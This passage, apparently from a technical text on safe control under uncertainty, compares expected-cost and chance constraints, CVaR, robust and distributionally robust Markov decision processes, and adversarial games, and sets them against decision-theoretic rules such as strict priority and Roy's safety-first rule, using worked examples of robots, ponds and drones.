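E[ c(x₀, u₀) + γ c(x₁, u₁) + γ² c(x₂, u₂) + … ] ≤ b

The CPO algorithm from the Safety Gymnasium experiment uses this form of constraint. The form is convenient because the cost adds up the same way as the reward, so a learning program can estimate both with the same methods.

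A limit on an average can still allow a rare disaster. Suppose c is the damage in dollars and b is 10. The limit then allows a policy that scratches the paint on every run, doing $10 of damage each time, and also one that does no damage on 999 runs and $10,000 of damage on the thousandth.

If the first failure costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the designer does not discount the cost, then the expected cost equals the probability of failure, and a limit on it is a chance constraint. With discounting, late failures add very little to the expected cost. A robot that stands at position 2 of the ledge will eventually fall with probability one, but with γ = 0.9 its expected discounted cost is only about 0.083, so it would meet a limit of 0.1.

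A policy can also meet a limit on an average by taking a large risk only occasionally. Standing at position 2 for one step carries a 1% risk of a fall. If the limit is 0.1%, the robot can decide at random before each run whether to stand there, with a probability of one in ten, provided it takes no other risks. The average risk is then exactly 0.1%, but on one run in ten the robot takes ten times the permitted risk. A policy can meet a chance constraint in the same way.

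### Averaging the worst outcomes

*Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is a measure from finance that averages the worst fraction α of outcomes. Let Z be the largest violation during a run, meaning the lowest safety margin with its sign reversed. Then

CVaR_α(Z) = min over s of { s + E[ max(Z − s, 0) ] / α }

The best s is the value at which the worst fraction of outcomes begins, and the other term adds the average excess beyond it. Suppose a pond peaks 1 foot below its rim in 95% of storms, overflows by half a foot in 4% and by 3 feet in 1%.

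| Fraction α | CVaR of the overflow, in feet |
|---|---|
| 100% | −0.9 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 5% | 1 |
| 1% | 3 |

If the rarest storms caused an overflow of 8 feet instead of 3, the probability of an overflow would still be 5%, but the CVaR at 5% would rise from 1 foot to 2. A chance constraint does not reflect this difference because it limits only the probability of failure.

#### Graded safe sets

Chapman and colleagues (2019) define a safe set for each pair of numbers α and r, containing the states from which some policy keeps CVaR_α(Z) at or below r over a fixed number of steps. Lowering α or r shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. The set is the same as that of Abate and colleagues when α = 1 and the violation is 1 for any failure and 0 otherwise. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the largest violation that has positive probability, so the result approaches that of the game if the support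 is D.

With r = 0, the probability of failure is at most α. The converse does not hold, because CVaR also depends on the size of each violation. From position 1 of the ledge, a fall counts as 0.5 and every other run as −0.5. The average of the worst outcomes is therefore zero or less only if α is at least twice the probability of a fall.

| α | Probability of a fall is at most α | CVaR is at most 0 |
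|---|---|---|
| 5% | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
| 1.5% | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {2, 3, 4, 5} |
| 0.015% | {2, 3, 4, 5} | {3, 4, 5} |

They applied the method to a stormwater pond that overflows at 5 feet, during a four-hour storm. The inflow in each five-minute step was a random draw from ten values, with probabilities based on simulated storms. Even if the pond started empty, the CVaR of the overflow was at least 0.25 feet for most values of α, so they concluded that the pond is probably too small. The best policy here is to leave the valve open, so they could check their algorithm against 100,000 simulated runs from each starting level. The results were similar except at the smallest values of α. They had not yet proved that the algorithm was correct.

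#### Comparing designs for two tanks

Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, found an exact method. They add the largest violation so far to the state, solve the problem for many values of s and pick the best. Their example has two linked tanks that spill into a sewer when they are too full. They compared three changes to the design by counting the starting water levels from which the CVaR of the excess height stays within 1 foot. The table gives the increase over the original design:

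| Change | α = 99% | α = 5% | α = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump instead of a valve between the tanks | 93% | 210% | 900% |
| Extra outlet from the first tank | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Second tank 20% larger | 34% | 71% | 330% |

The percentages for the pump rise steeply partly because the original design has few safe starting levels when α is small. Still, the three changes rank in the same order at every α, which is useful to a town that can afford only one. Chapman and colleagues argue that designing ordinary infrastructure for the worst case may cost too much, and that α lets engineers choose how pessimistic to be.

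The exact calculation took about 54 hours on 30 processor cores for the four designs. The 2021 paper by Chapman and colleagues on risk-sensitive safety has a faster approximation, based on the inequality

CVaR_α(Z) ≤ (1/k) log( E[ e^(kz₀) + e^(kz₁) + … ] / α )

where zₜ is the violation at time t and k is a number of at least 1 that the designer chooses. For large k, the logarithm of the sum, divided by k, is close to the largest violation. The expectation is an ordinary expected total, and since α only divides it, one calculation serves for every α. This takes about ten minutes per design on a laptop. The bound can only make the safe set too small, but it exaggerated the benefit of the pump, at 1,400% instead of 900% for the smallest α.

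#### Plans that stop being optimal

CVaR does not satisfy Bellman's principle of optimality on the original states. Suppose one storm in ten makes a pond overflow by 2 feet whatever the operator does. With α = 10%, CVaR averages the overflow over those storms only, so a plan that lets the pond overflow by a foot in every milder storm has the same CVaR as a plan that prevents this. But once the operator sees that a storm is mild, recalculating CVaR with the same α would favour preventing the overflow.

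Chapman and colleagues mention two ways to handle this problem. The controller can commit to the original plan, or the designer can treat the problem as a game against the controller's future self. Expected return and the worst-case game do not have this problem, so both allow the simple backward recursions of the earlier sections.

### An opponent with limited powers

CVaR can also be described as a game against an opponent who changes the probabilities. As Chapman and colleagues explain, CVaR_α(Z) is the highest expected value of Z that the opponent can produce if no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely. At α = 5%, the opponent can multiply a probability by up to 20. In the first pond example, the opponent can therefore raise the probability of a 0.5-foot overflow from 4% to 80% and that of a 3-foot overflow from 1% to 20%. The average overflow is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 =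 1 foot, as in the table.

The distributions that the opponent may choose form an *ambiguity set*. In *distributionally robust* safety analysis, the designer usually specifies such a set A for each step, and the recursion becomes

Pₙ₊₁(x) = max over u of min over p in A of E_p[ Pₙ(x′) ]

where E_p is the average under p. If A contains one distribution, this is stochastic reachability. If A contains every distribution on D, the opponent can make any disturbance certain, and only the worst-case safe states keep a guarantee of one. The disturbance set that Seo and Bajcsy built for their egg-serving robot is of this kind, since it contains distributions close to the model's prediction.

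Suppose the designer knows only an upper limit on the probability of a gust on the ledge. The opponent then always chooses that limit, because more gusts never help the robot.

| Upper limit on the gust probability | Guaranteed chance of safety from position 2 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.99% |
| 2% | 99.96% |
| 5% | 99.74% |
| 100% | 0 |

Position 2 meets a requirement of 0.999 if the limit is below about 3.1%. The gusts need not be independent, because the opponent may choose a new distribution after each step. But the limit has to hold after every history, including one that ends with a gust.

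Chapman and colleagues also propose a risk measure related to CVaR that limits the opponent at each step. With T steps, the opponent may multiply a probability by at most (1/α)^(1/T) at each one, or about 1.21 for α = 1% and 24 steps. The resulting risk lies between the ordinary average and CVaR, and a backward recursion on the original states gives an upper bound on this risk.

#### Hostile actions in random weather

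In a stochastic game, the opponent picks an action and chance decides the rest. Ding and colleagues' first example is a single step of the system

x′ = 2x + u + d + w

in which u, d and w all lie between −1 and 1. The controller picks u, the opponent sees it and picks d, and w is uniformly random. The controller wants x′ to be within 0.25 of zero. From x = 0.4, its best action is −0.8, which cancels 2x. The opponent then pushes as hard as it can to one side, and the controller succeeds with a probability of one in eight. Without the opponent, the probability would be one in four. If the opponent also controlled w, it would be zero.

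Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues, in *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*, applied this to a quadrotor that must hover over a moving ground vehicle. They let the opponent choose the vehicle's acceleration, up to 0.4 metres per second squared, because the driver might act with a purpose. They treated errors in the model and the motors as Gaussian noise, since they had statistics for these but no firm bounds. The calculation finds the relative positions and speeds from which the quadrotor gets within 0.2 metres of its target in under a second with at least 80% probability, however the vehicle accelerates within that limit. The 80% applies to one of the two horizontal directions, so the chance of success in both can be lower.

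Ding and colleagues applied a similar method to two aircraft. The second aircraft could fly straight or turn left or right, and the wind was random. They computed the probability that the aircraft would come within five nautical miles of each other over two and a half minutes if the second pilot made the worst possible turns. An air traffic system could order an evasive turn wherever this probability exceeded, say, 1%. The computation used a grid of about 715,000 points, even with only three state variables.

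### How fast the bounds grow

The downside of a worst-case assumption is easiest to measure when errors add up over time. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) compares two ways to bound how far noise can move a system from its noiseless path.

In the worst-case calculation, the designer first truncates the noise. By the union bound, if each of t errors exceeds a limit with probability at most δ/t, then all of them stay within it with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer then assumes that every error is as large as this limit and points in the same direction. In the stochastic calculation, independent errors partly cancel, so their variances add up instead of their sizes. If the system neither amplifies nor corrects past errors, and x has one dimension, the bounds are

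worst case: σt √(2 log(2t/δ))

stochastic: σ√t √(2 log(2/δ))

where σ measures the size of the noise and log is the natural logarithm. The first grows slightly faster than t and the second grows as the square root of t. The stochastic bound covers only the position at time t, but by the union bound, replacing δ with δ/t makes it cover the whole path. For a drone that drifts without a position sensor, with σ = 1 centimetre and δ = 0.1%, this gives:

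| Steps | Truncated worst case | Stochastic, final position | Stochastic, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 cm | 3.9 cm | 3.9 cm |
| 100 | 4.9 m | 39 cm | 49 cm |
| 10,000 | 580 m | 3.9 m | 5.8 m |

After 10,000 steps, the worst-case bound is a hundred times as large as the stochastic bound for the whole path. A designer who used the worst-case bound would have to keep the drone more than half a kilometre from any wall.

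The gap is much smaller if the machine can correct its drift. Suppose only 90% of any deviation remains after each step. After 10,000 steps, the worst-case bound is then about 58 centimetres and the whole-path bound is about 13 centimetres. The comparison therefore counts most strongly against worst-case analysis for systems that cannot observe or correct their errors. In the game between controller and disturbance, the controller can respond at every step.

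Unbounded noise has no finite worst-case bound unless it is truncated. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (Jafarpour, Liu and Chen, 2024) derives a probabilistic bound that stays finite even for Brownian motion. Reducing δ, the allowed probability of exceeding the bound, from one in a thousand to one in a billion increases the probabilistic bound for the final position by only 68%.

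### What the probabilities depend on

Defenders of the worst-case approach can reply that this last figure depends on an assumption about very rare events. The bound requires *sub-Gaussian* noise, whose extreme values are at least as rare as those of a bell curve, and few machines have run long enough to check this at probabilities of one in a billion. If the designer knows only the variance, the general bound grows as √(1/δ) instead of √(log(1/δ)), so reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a billion multiplies the distance by 1,000.

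Bounded noise with an average of zero is sub-Gaussian, so a designer who trusts D can avoid part of this problem. But the errors must also be independent, and their average must actually be zero. If a light wind pushes the drifting drone an average of 1 millimetre per step in one direction, the drone moves 10 metres in 10,000 steps. That is more than the 5.8 metres in the table, although the push is only a tenth of σ. The truncated worst case of 580 metres covers it.

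Dependence between gusts has a similar effect on the ledge. Suppose gusts still occur at 1% of steps on average, but half of all gusts are followed by another. A robot at position 2 that moves +1 has a 1% chance of being thrown to position 1, and from there it falls half the time. Its chance of falling is about 0.5%, fifty times as high as with independent gusts, so it no longer meets the requirement of 0.999. A designer who measured only how often gusts occur would not notice the added risk. The worst-case safe set is still {3, 4, 5}, because the game already allows any number of gusts in a row.

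Bertsekas and Rhodes noted that the limits of a disturbance can be easier to find than its probabilities. For example, a designer can often justify a maximum wind speed without knowing how gusts follow one another.

To cover clustered gusts, an ambiguity set has to allow a gust probability of 50%, because that is the probability after a gust. The guaranteed chance of safety from position 2 then drops to 67%, although the true chance is 99.5%. The designer can recover the 99.5% figure by recording in the state whether the last step had a gust, but must first find out that gusts cluster and how strongly.

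## Should the reward be optimised against an opponent as well?

The mixed problem requires safety against an opponent but averages the reward over random disturbances. A designer could instead maximise the reward that the controller can guarantee against an opponent. This makes sense if the probabilities are uncertain or if a rival really does choose the disturbances. Otherwise it tends to lower the average reward without making the machine safer, since the constraint already rules out failure. It also creates a new difficulty, because the disturbance that reduces the reward most may not be the most dangerous one.

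### Robust Markov decision processes

A *robust Markov decision process* applies ambiguity sets to the reward. Each state and action has a set P(x, u) of possible distributions of the next state, and the value of a policy is its lowest expected return over all of them. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proves that the best guaranteed return satisfies

V(x) = max over u of min over p in P(x, u) of E_p[ r(x, u) + γ V(x′) ]

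The operator in this *robust Bellman equation* is a contraction with factor γ, so the equation has only one solution. Nilim and El Ghaoui gave a similar equation in a 2002 report on aircraft routing. Iyengar credits them with efficient methods for solving it, but notes that they did not prove that its solution is the guaranteed return.

For example, suppose a delivery drone is either in service or under repair. In service, it can fly fast and earn 10 per step or fly slowly and earn 6. At each fast step a rotor wears out with probability q, and the drone has to land for repairs. This costs time but endangers nobody. A repair ends with probability 1/9 at each step and earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value R of being under repair is half the value S of being in service:

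R = 0.9 × (1/9 × S + 8/9 × R), so R = S/2

If the drone always flies fast, then

S = 10 + 0.9 × ((1 − q) × S + q × S/2), so S = 10 / (0.1 + 0.45q)

| Chance q of a worn rotor | Return if fast | Return if slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 10% | 69.0 | 60 |
| 20% | 52.6 | 60 |

A designer who puts q at 10% and maximises expected return chooses to fly fast. If the designer instead allows any q from 0 to 20%, they have to plan for 20%, because more repairs never help the drone, and so they choose to fly slowly. If q is 10%, flying slowly gives a return 13% lower than flying fast.

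Iyengar measured a similar loss of reward in three randomly generated problems in which the controller decides when to stop and collect a reward. With sets wide enough for 95% confidence, the robust policies earned about 15% less than the ordinary policies under the estimated probabilities, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. Iyengar suggests that the two kinds of policy differ in only a few critical states, and calls the results preliminary.

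### What the opponent may choose

The robust Bellman equation relies on *rectangularity*, the assumption that the opponent's choice at one state and action does not limit its choices anywhere else. The minimum over a whole run then splits into a minimum for the present step and minima for later steps, so the calculation can work backwards. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that this assumption lets the usual algorithms carry over efficiently.

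The assumption can let the opponent combine probabilities that can't occur together in reality. Iyengar's example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, of which between 10 and 50 are blue. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is one in three however many balls are blue. But a rectangular opponent can assume 10 blue balls at the first step, so that the ball is not green with probability 40/90, and 50 at the second, so that a ball that isn't green is red with probability 30/80. The chance of red then appears to be one in six.

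For the drone, rectangularity lets q change at every step, even if it is a fixed property of the rotors. This does not affect the table, because Iyengar proves that an opponent who must choose only once does as much damage to a policy that depends only on the present state as an opponent who can keep changing. The difference matters if the controller can learn. With a fixed q, the drone could fly fast for a while, count the repairs and then decide. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise warns that a set of transition probabilities, a distribution over models and a single unknown model can be three different control problems. Iyengar judges whether rectangularity is suitable by how fast conditions change. It may suit a road network, where delays can change before a driver returns to the same junction, but not a data network, where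 traffic returns within moments.

A weaker version, *s-rectangularity*, makes the opponent jointly fix the distributions for all actions at a state. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If the opponent may choose p separately for each action, it can always send the controller to the bad state. If it must choose one p for both, a controller that picks its action by tossing a coin reaches the good state half the time. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), computers can still solve such problems efficiently if the uncertainty sets are compact and convex.

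The designer also has to keep the sets small. In *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, Lutter, Mannor and colleagues point out that an opponent with too much power prevents the controller from learning the task. They model errors in the state, the motors, the sensors and the physical parameters as separate opponents, because a single opponent with one large set would make the policy too cautious.

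### The worst wind for reward and the worst wind for safety

Maximising guaranteed reward does not replace the safety constraint. On the ledge, with the rewards used earlier, it happens to keep the robot safe, because the robot collects no reward after a fall. But if the reward at position 2 were 25 instead of 6, a robot at position 3 could guarantee 25.5 by standing still, because the worst the opponent can do is push it to position 2, where it collects 25 before it falls. The best safe policy guarantees only 21.

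If the designer keeps the safety constraint and adds an opponent for reward, the worst case for reward can differ from the worst case for safety. Suppose a robot stands still at position 4, with the original rewards. A gust would push it towards the cliff to position 3, where it earns 3 instead of 2. Calm air is therefore the worst case for reward, even though the gust is the worst case for safety.

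Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, seek the highest worst-case reward among policies whose worst-case safety score is at least b. Both the reward and the safety score are expected totals over a fixed-length episode, so the safety requirement still permits rare failures.

The usual method adds the safety score to the reward with some weight and lets one opponent minimise the sum. That opponent has to choose a single disturbance, although the original problem judges reward and safety each at its own worst. Suppose a drone has three policies, the wind blows from the north or the south, and the safety score must be at least 4:

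| Policy | Reward, safety in north wind | Reward, safety in south wind | Worst reward | Worst safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 10 | 10, 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1, 8 | 8, 5 | 1 | 5 |

A breaks the limit, and B has a better worst-case reward than C, so B is the right choice. But no weight on safety selects B. With a weight of 1, the lowest sums are 12 for A, 10 for B and 9 for C. With a weight of 2, they are 14, 15 and 17. A beats B at every weight below 5/3, and C beats B at every weight above 4/3.

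In an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, if at least one policy meets the limit with a margin, there is a weight for which the weighted problem has the same best value as the constrained problem. This property is called *strong duality*. Ganguly and colleagues explain that it can fail here because the two minimisations do not combine into one.

#### The rectified penalty

Their remedy is to penalise violations without rewarding extra safety:

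max over π of min over opponents of { J_r − λ max(b − J_u, 0) }

Here J_r is the total reward, J_u is the total safety score, and λ is a large fixed weight. If a policy meets the limit against every opponent, the penalty is always zero, so the opponent can lower the score only by reducing the reward. With λ = 10, the three policies score −10, 5 and 1, so B scores highest, as it does for any λ above 2.5.

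Ganguly and colleagues build this penalty into a learning algorithm that does not know the dynamics in advance. For every state and pair of moves, the algorithm predicts the next state with an error band. It chooses the controller's policy using the most favourable model within the bands and the opponent's policy using the least favourable. Over T episodes of H steps, the total shortfall in worst-case reward and the total violation each grow at most in proportion to

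β^H C^H H^1.5 √(TΓ)

where β sets the width of the bands, Γ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, and C depends on how sharply the system and the policies respond to small changes. (For the reward, the constant of proportionality also depends on λ.) If β^H √Γ grows more slowly than √T, the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero.

The proof assumes that the noise is sub-Gaussian and independent from step to step, that the dynamics, policies and rewards are continuous, and that the true dynamics lie inside the error bands with high probability. The resulting bound grows exponentially with episode length and allows violations during learning. It counts only violations under the opponent that the algorithm chose for that episode, and that opponent may not be the worst one.

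In simulation, Ganguly and colleagues compared the method with an unconstrained version. On a cart that balances a pole, their controller reached nearly the maximum reward of 500 and stayed within its cost limit, while the unconstrained version broke the limit from about the 1,000th episode onwards. On a pendulum, the unconstrained version earned more reward but remained unsafe.

### Capping reward with safety

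Rao and colleagues also train one policy for both aims, but they combine reward and safety with a minimum instead of a sum. Their *joint Bellman operator* computes

Q(x, u, d) = (1 − γ) min{ r, K g(x) } + γ min{ r + E[V(x′)], K S(x, u, d) }

where V(x′) is the max over u′ of the min over d′ of Q(x′, u′, d′), S is the discounted safety value of the policy being learned, and K is a scale that the designer chooses. If neither cap applies, this is the ordinary r + γ E[V(x′)].

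Suppose an unsafe action has a task value of 50 and a safety value of −0.5. The cap replaces the 50 with a negative number, so any safe action scores higher. The cap also lets the opponent lower Q further by making the safety value negative than by taking away reward, because rewards are never negative.

S and Q depend on each other. The safety value S has to describe the current policy, but a tiny change in Q can change which action is best and make S jump. Rao and colleagues therefore update S with larger steps than Q, so that S has almost settled before Q changes much.

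For finite models, learning provably converges to a policy that stays in the maximal safe set and earns the highest worst-case return of any safe policy. The proof requires unbiased samples, bounded estimates, suitable step sizes, a large enough K, and a Q that ends up close to one that separates safe from unsafe actions. It also assumes that unsafe actions get clearly negative safety values, which excludes models where averaging over the next states hides a rare failure. The theorem covers only the final policy, not safety during training.

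#### How large must the scale be?

The cap compares a total of rewards with a distance, so the result depends on K. With K = 1 on the ledge, safe actions at position 4 have caps of at most 3.5, while the best returns are about 20. Safety then decides between safe actions as well, and the robot retreats to position 5. To let reward decide, K has to be at least

K* = (2 − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ) δ)

where R_max is the highest reward per step and δ is the lowest safety value that a safe policy can have inside the safe set. For the ledge, this is 1.1 × 6 / (0.1 × 2.5) = 26.4.

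In many continuous systems, safe states lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so δ is zero and no finite K is certain to be enough. The policy still earns at least as much as the best policy that keeps its safety value above (2 − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ) K). With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and K = 1,000, that extra margin is about 0.1, or 10 centimetres if g is in metres.

Rao and colleagues measured the effect on a simple vehicle with no disturbances, whose target lay just outside the permitted area. They computed every value exactly and compared each policy's return with the best safe return:

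| Method | Average shortfall | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Joint operator, K = 1,000 | 5.61 | 0 |
| Joint operator, K = 10,000 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Joint operator, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Switching filter added after training | 0.45 | 0 |
| Projection filter added after training | 0.30 | 0 |

At K = 10,000, the joint operator still did worse than either filter. By the separation theorem, a policy trained with a perfect filter in place would also have a shortfall of zero, and it needs no K.

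With neural networks, a large K can make training unstable, so they tuned it by hand to values between 200 and 1,200. They tested the method on 11 simulated robot tasks in which an opponent pushed the robot's body, with 1,500 test runs per task. The average number of violations per run never exceeded 0.03. The joint policy also earned more reward than a filtered policy in ten of the tasks, for example 3,267 against 1,170 on a hopping robot. But the filtered policy had again learned its task without the filter, so this comparison is not evidence against training with the filter in place.

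### Rivals with aims of their own

In a race or a ball game, both sides try to win and one player's gain is the other's loss, so it is accurate to model the opponent as minimising the controller's reward. In their contest between four-legged robots, Wu and colleagues trained the task policy against such opponents, including earlier versions of itself and of its rival. They used a separate, worst-case opponent for the safety filter.

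Wu and colleagues measured how easily a rival can beat each policy. A policy's *exploitability* is the result that best play guarantees (the value of the game) minus the policy's result against its most damaging rival. The value is zero when both sides have the same task. They estimated exploitability as the highest net win rate (wins minus losses, as a share of games) that any method in their tournament achieved against the policy. The estimate was 0.11 for policies trained inside the filter and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the rest. These figures are lower bounds, since a rival trained specifically to beat a policy might do better.

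| Training method | Win rate | Games without a violation | Win rate, filter added later | Games without a violation, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Game ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

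Adding the filter after training made the other robots safer but hardly helped them win, because their policies had not learned to work with it. The robots trained inside the filter still broke a rule in one in ten games, because the learned filter is imperfect.

A real robot also played against a person, with ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. The robot trained inside the filter succeeded in seven rounds in each role. The best alternative succeeded in five attacks and six defences. Ten rounds are too few to separate such close results, but the gap to the weakest method, which never succeeded in either role, is clear.

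Most other people are not rivals in this sense. Ganguly and colleagues give the example of a car merging into a busy lane, where an aggressive move may provoke another driver to block it. That driver reacts to the car but does not want to minimise its reward. A car that planned its journey as if every driver did might never merge. Predicting how drivers respond is more useful for optimising the reward, while the safety filter can still guard against a driver who refuses to yield.

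### When a known distribution is the better model for reward

Optimising the average reward is suitable when the disturbances do not respond to the controller, the machine can recover from bad luck, and the designer has enough data to estimate the probabilities. Worn rotors and ordinary wind often meet these conditions. The losses they cause recur many times over a machine's life, so a policy with a higher average usually collects more reward in the long run. Optimising only safety against an opponent need not reduce the reward much. Li and colleagues did this and report that, with no opponent present, the rewards were comparable to those of other methods.

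An ambiguity set for the reward is a reasonable precaution when there is little data, and Iyengar shows how to build one from the statistical uncertainty of the estimates. Suppose the drone has made 100 fast steps and worn out 10 rotors. A 95% confidence interval for q then runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. Flying fast is better only if q is below 14.8%, so a cautious designer would have the drone fly slowly. After 1,000 steps and 100 worn rotors, the interval runs from about 8.3% to 12.0%. Flying fast earns at least 64.9 anywhere in that interval, so optimising the robust return now gives the same policy as optimising the expected return.

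## Is it coherent to treat the same disturbance in two ways?

The mixed problem uses the probability of a gust to average rewards but ignores it when judging safety. On the ledge, a designer who puts that probability at 0.01 calculates that the best safe policy has an expected return of 20.1 from position 4. The same designer would keep the robot away from position 2 even if the probability were one in a trillion. A critic can object that if the designer knows the probability well enough to average rewards, it makes no sense to ignore it when judging safety, and that if it is too unreliable for judging safety, it is unclear why anyone should trust the average.

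Oh and colleagues prove that the problem has a well-defined best return, but the critic asks whether a reasonable person would want to solve it. The usual standard for reasonable choice is expected utility theory, in which one probability distribution and one scale of value determine every choice, and a fall is just an outcome with a very low value.

A defender can reply that safety comes strictly before reward, that p is less reliable for rare events than for common ones, or that the worst case is a specification and not a belief.

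### What a penalty for falling can reproduce

An expected-utility maximiser would give a fall a penalty C and otherwise use p as usual. If q is the gust probability, the value V of standing at position 2 satisfies V = 6 + 0.9 × ((1 − q)V − qC), so

V = (6 − 0.9qC) / (1 − 0.9(1 − q))

| Gust probability q | No penalty | C = 1,000 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.0 | −27.5 | −82,500 |
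| 0.001 | 59.5 | 50.5 | −8,860 |
| One in a million | 60.0 | 60.0 | 51.0 |
| One in a billion | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

For a robot at position 4, walking to position 2 and standing there earns more than the best safe return if V is above about 19. As with the drone's rooftop route, no fixed penalty keeps the robot away from position 2 for every q, because V approaches 60 as q falls to zero.

For one known q, a large enough penalty reproduces the constraint. The penalty must also stop the robot from standing at position 3, where a fall takes three gusts. When q is 0.01, this requires a penalty of about 1.3 million. The required penalty grows roughly as 1/q³, so it is about 1.2 billion when q is 0.001.

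### Putting safety strictly first

Under *strict priority*, the robot chooses the policy with the lowest probability of failure and uses expected return only to break ties. Inside the maximal safe set of a finite model, the lowest probability of failure is zero, so for every q above zero the robot chooses the safe policy with the highest expected return.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out what this rule gives up. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that a person maximises expected utility exactly when their preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

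- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

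Strict priority violates only continuity. Let A be an endless run at position 2 without a fall, worth 60, let B be a safe run worth 20, and let C be a fall. With a penalty of 1,000 for a fall, a mixture of A and C with a 3.8% chance of C is as good as B. Under strict priority, the mixture is worse than B if there is any chance of C and better otherwise, so no mixture is equal to B. The maximal safe set changes abruptly at zero probability for the same reason.

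Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that satisfy the other three axioms can still be represented by a list of utilities, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary. Shakerinava and colleagues also assume that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it outweighs every difference between safe outcomes. The list then needs only two numbers, the probability of safety and the expected utility of the safe outcomes.

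They also prove that some policy without memory or randomness is best from every starting state, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. The proof discounts both numbers. The probability of never failing has no discount, but the conclusion still holds for avoiding a failure set in a finite model. With a limit on expected cost, however, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state. Such limits violate independence as well as continuity.

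Oh and colleagues describe their problem as the limit of such cost constraints when the permitted cost is zero or the cost of failure is infinite. Strict priority can rank policies that an infinite cost scores the same. From position 2, every policy has some chance of a fall, so with an infinite cost they would all score minus infinity. Under strict priority, the robot still moves +1, because that makes a fall least likely.

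The rule suits losses that no number of deliveries can make up for, such as a death. It also doesn't require the designer to agree on C or estimate q. But it requires giving up any amount of reward for any reduction in risk. That is tolerable on the ledge, where several policies have no risk. In the corridor with Gaussian gusts, every policy has some risk, so reward could only decide between policies with exactly the same risk. A drone would abandon a day's deliveries to reduce its chance of a crash from 1 in a million to 0.999999 in a million. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict ordering is appropriate only where people cannot trade one aim against the other, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

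Strict priority also isn't a reason to make D wider than the support of p. If gusts have probability zero under p, the robot goes to position 2.

### Roy's safety-first rule

The economist A. D. Roy proposed a different rule for investors in 1952, in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets*. The investor names a disastrous return d and tries to make the chance of ending at or below it as small as possible. Roy assumed that the investor knows only the mean m and standard deviation σ of each investment's return. For m above d, Chebyshev's inequality then gives

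P(return ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (m − d)²

so the investor picks the investment with the highest (m − d)/σ. Suppose the disaster level is a loss of 10%. A fund with a mean return of 5% and a standard deviation of 5% scores 3, which limits the chance of disaster to 11%. A fund with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10% scores 2, for a limit of 25%. Roy's investor picks the fund with the lower mean.

Like strict priority, Roy's rule puts reducing the chance of disaster first, but it has no second stage. If a designer only minimised the exact chance of a fall on the ledge, standing at position 4 and waiting at position 5 would be equally good. Roy's rule doesn't require the chance of disaster to be zero, so it is still useful when every option carries some risk. It also doesn't need a full distribution, because Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution with the given mean and standard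 deviation.

### When p is reliable only for common events

The critic assumes that p is equally reliable for both purposes. Suppose the robot has taken a million steps without meeting a gust, so q could be anything from zero to about three in a million. The best safe return from position 4 is 20 + 9q, which varies by less than 0.00003 over that range. With a penalty of 10 million for a fall, the value of standing at position 2 varies from 60 to −210. So the designer can know q well enough to average the rewards of safe policies but not well enough to decide whether position 2 is acceptable.

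People often treat poorly known probabilities differently from well-known ones. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment with two urns of 100 balls. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds black and red balls in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer urn A. No single distribution fits these choices, because black and red from urn B would each need a probability below one half. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg considered such behaviour deliberate and orderly. He wrote that many people act "as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely" than their best estimates suggest, without actually expecting the worst.

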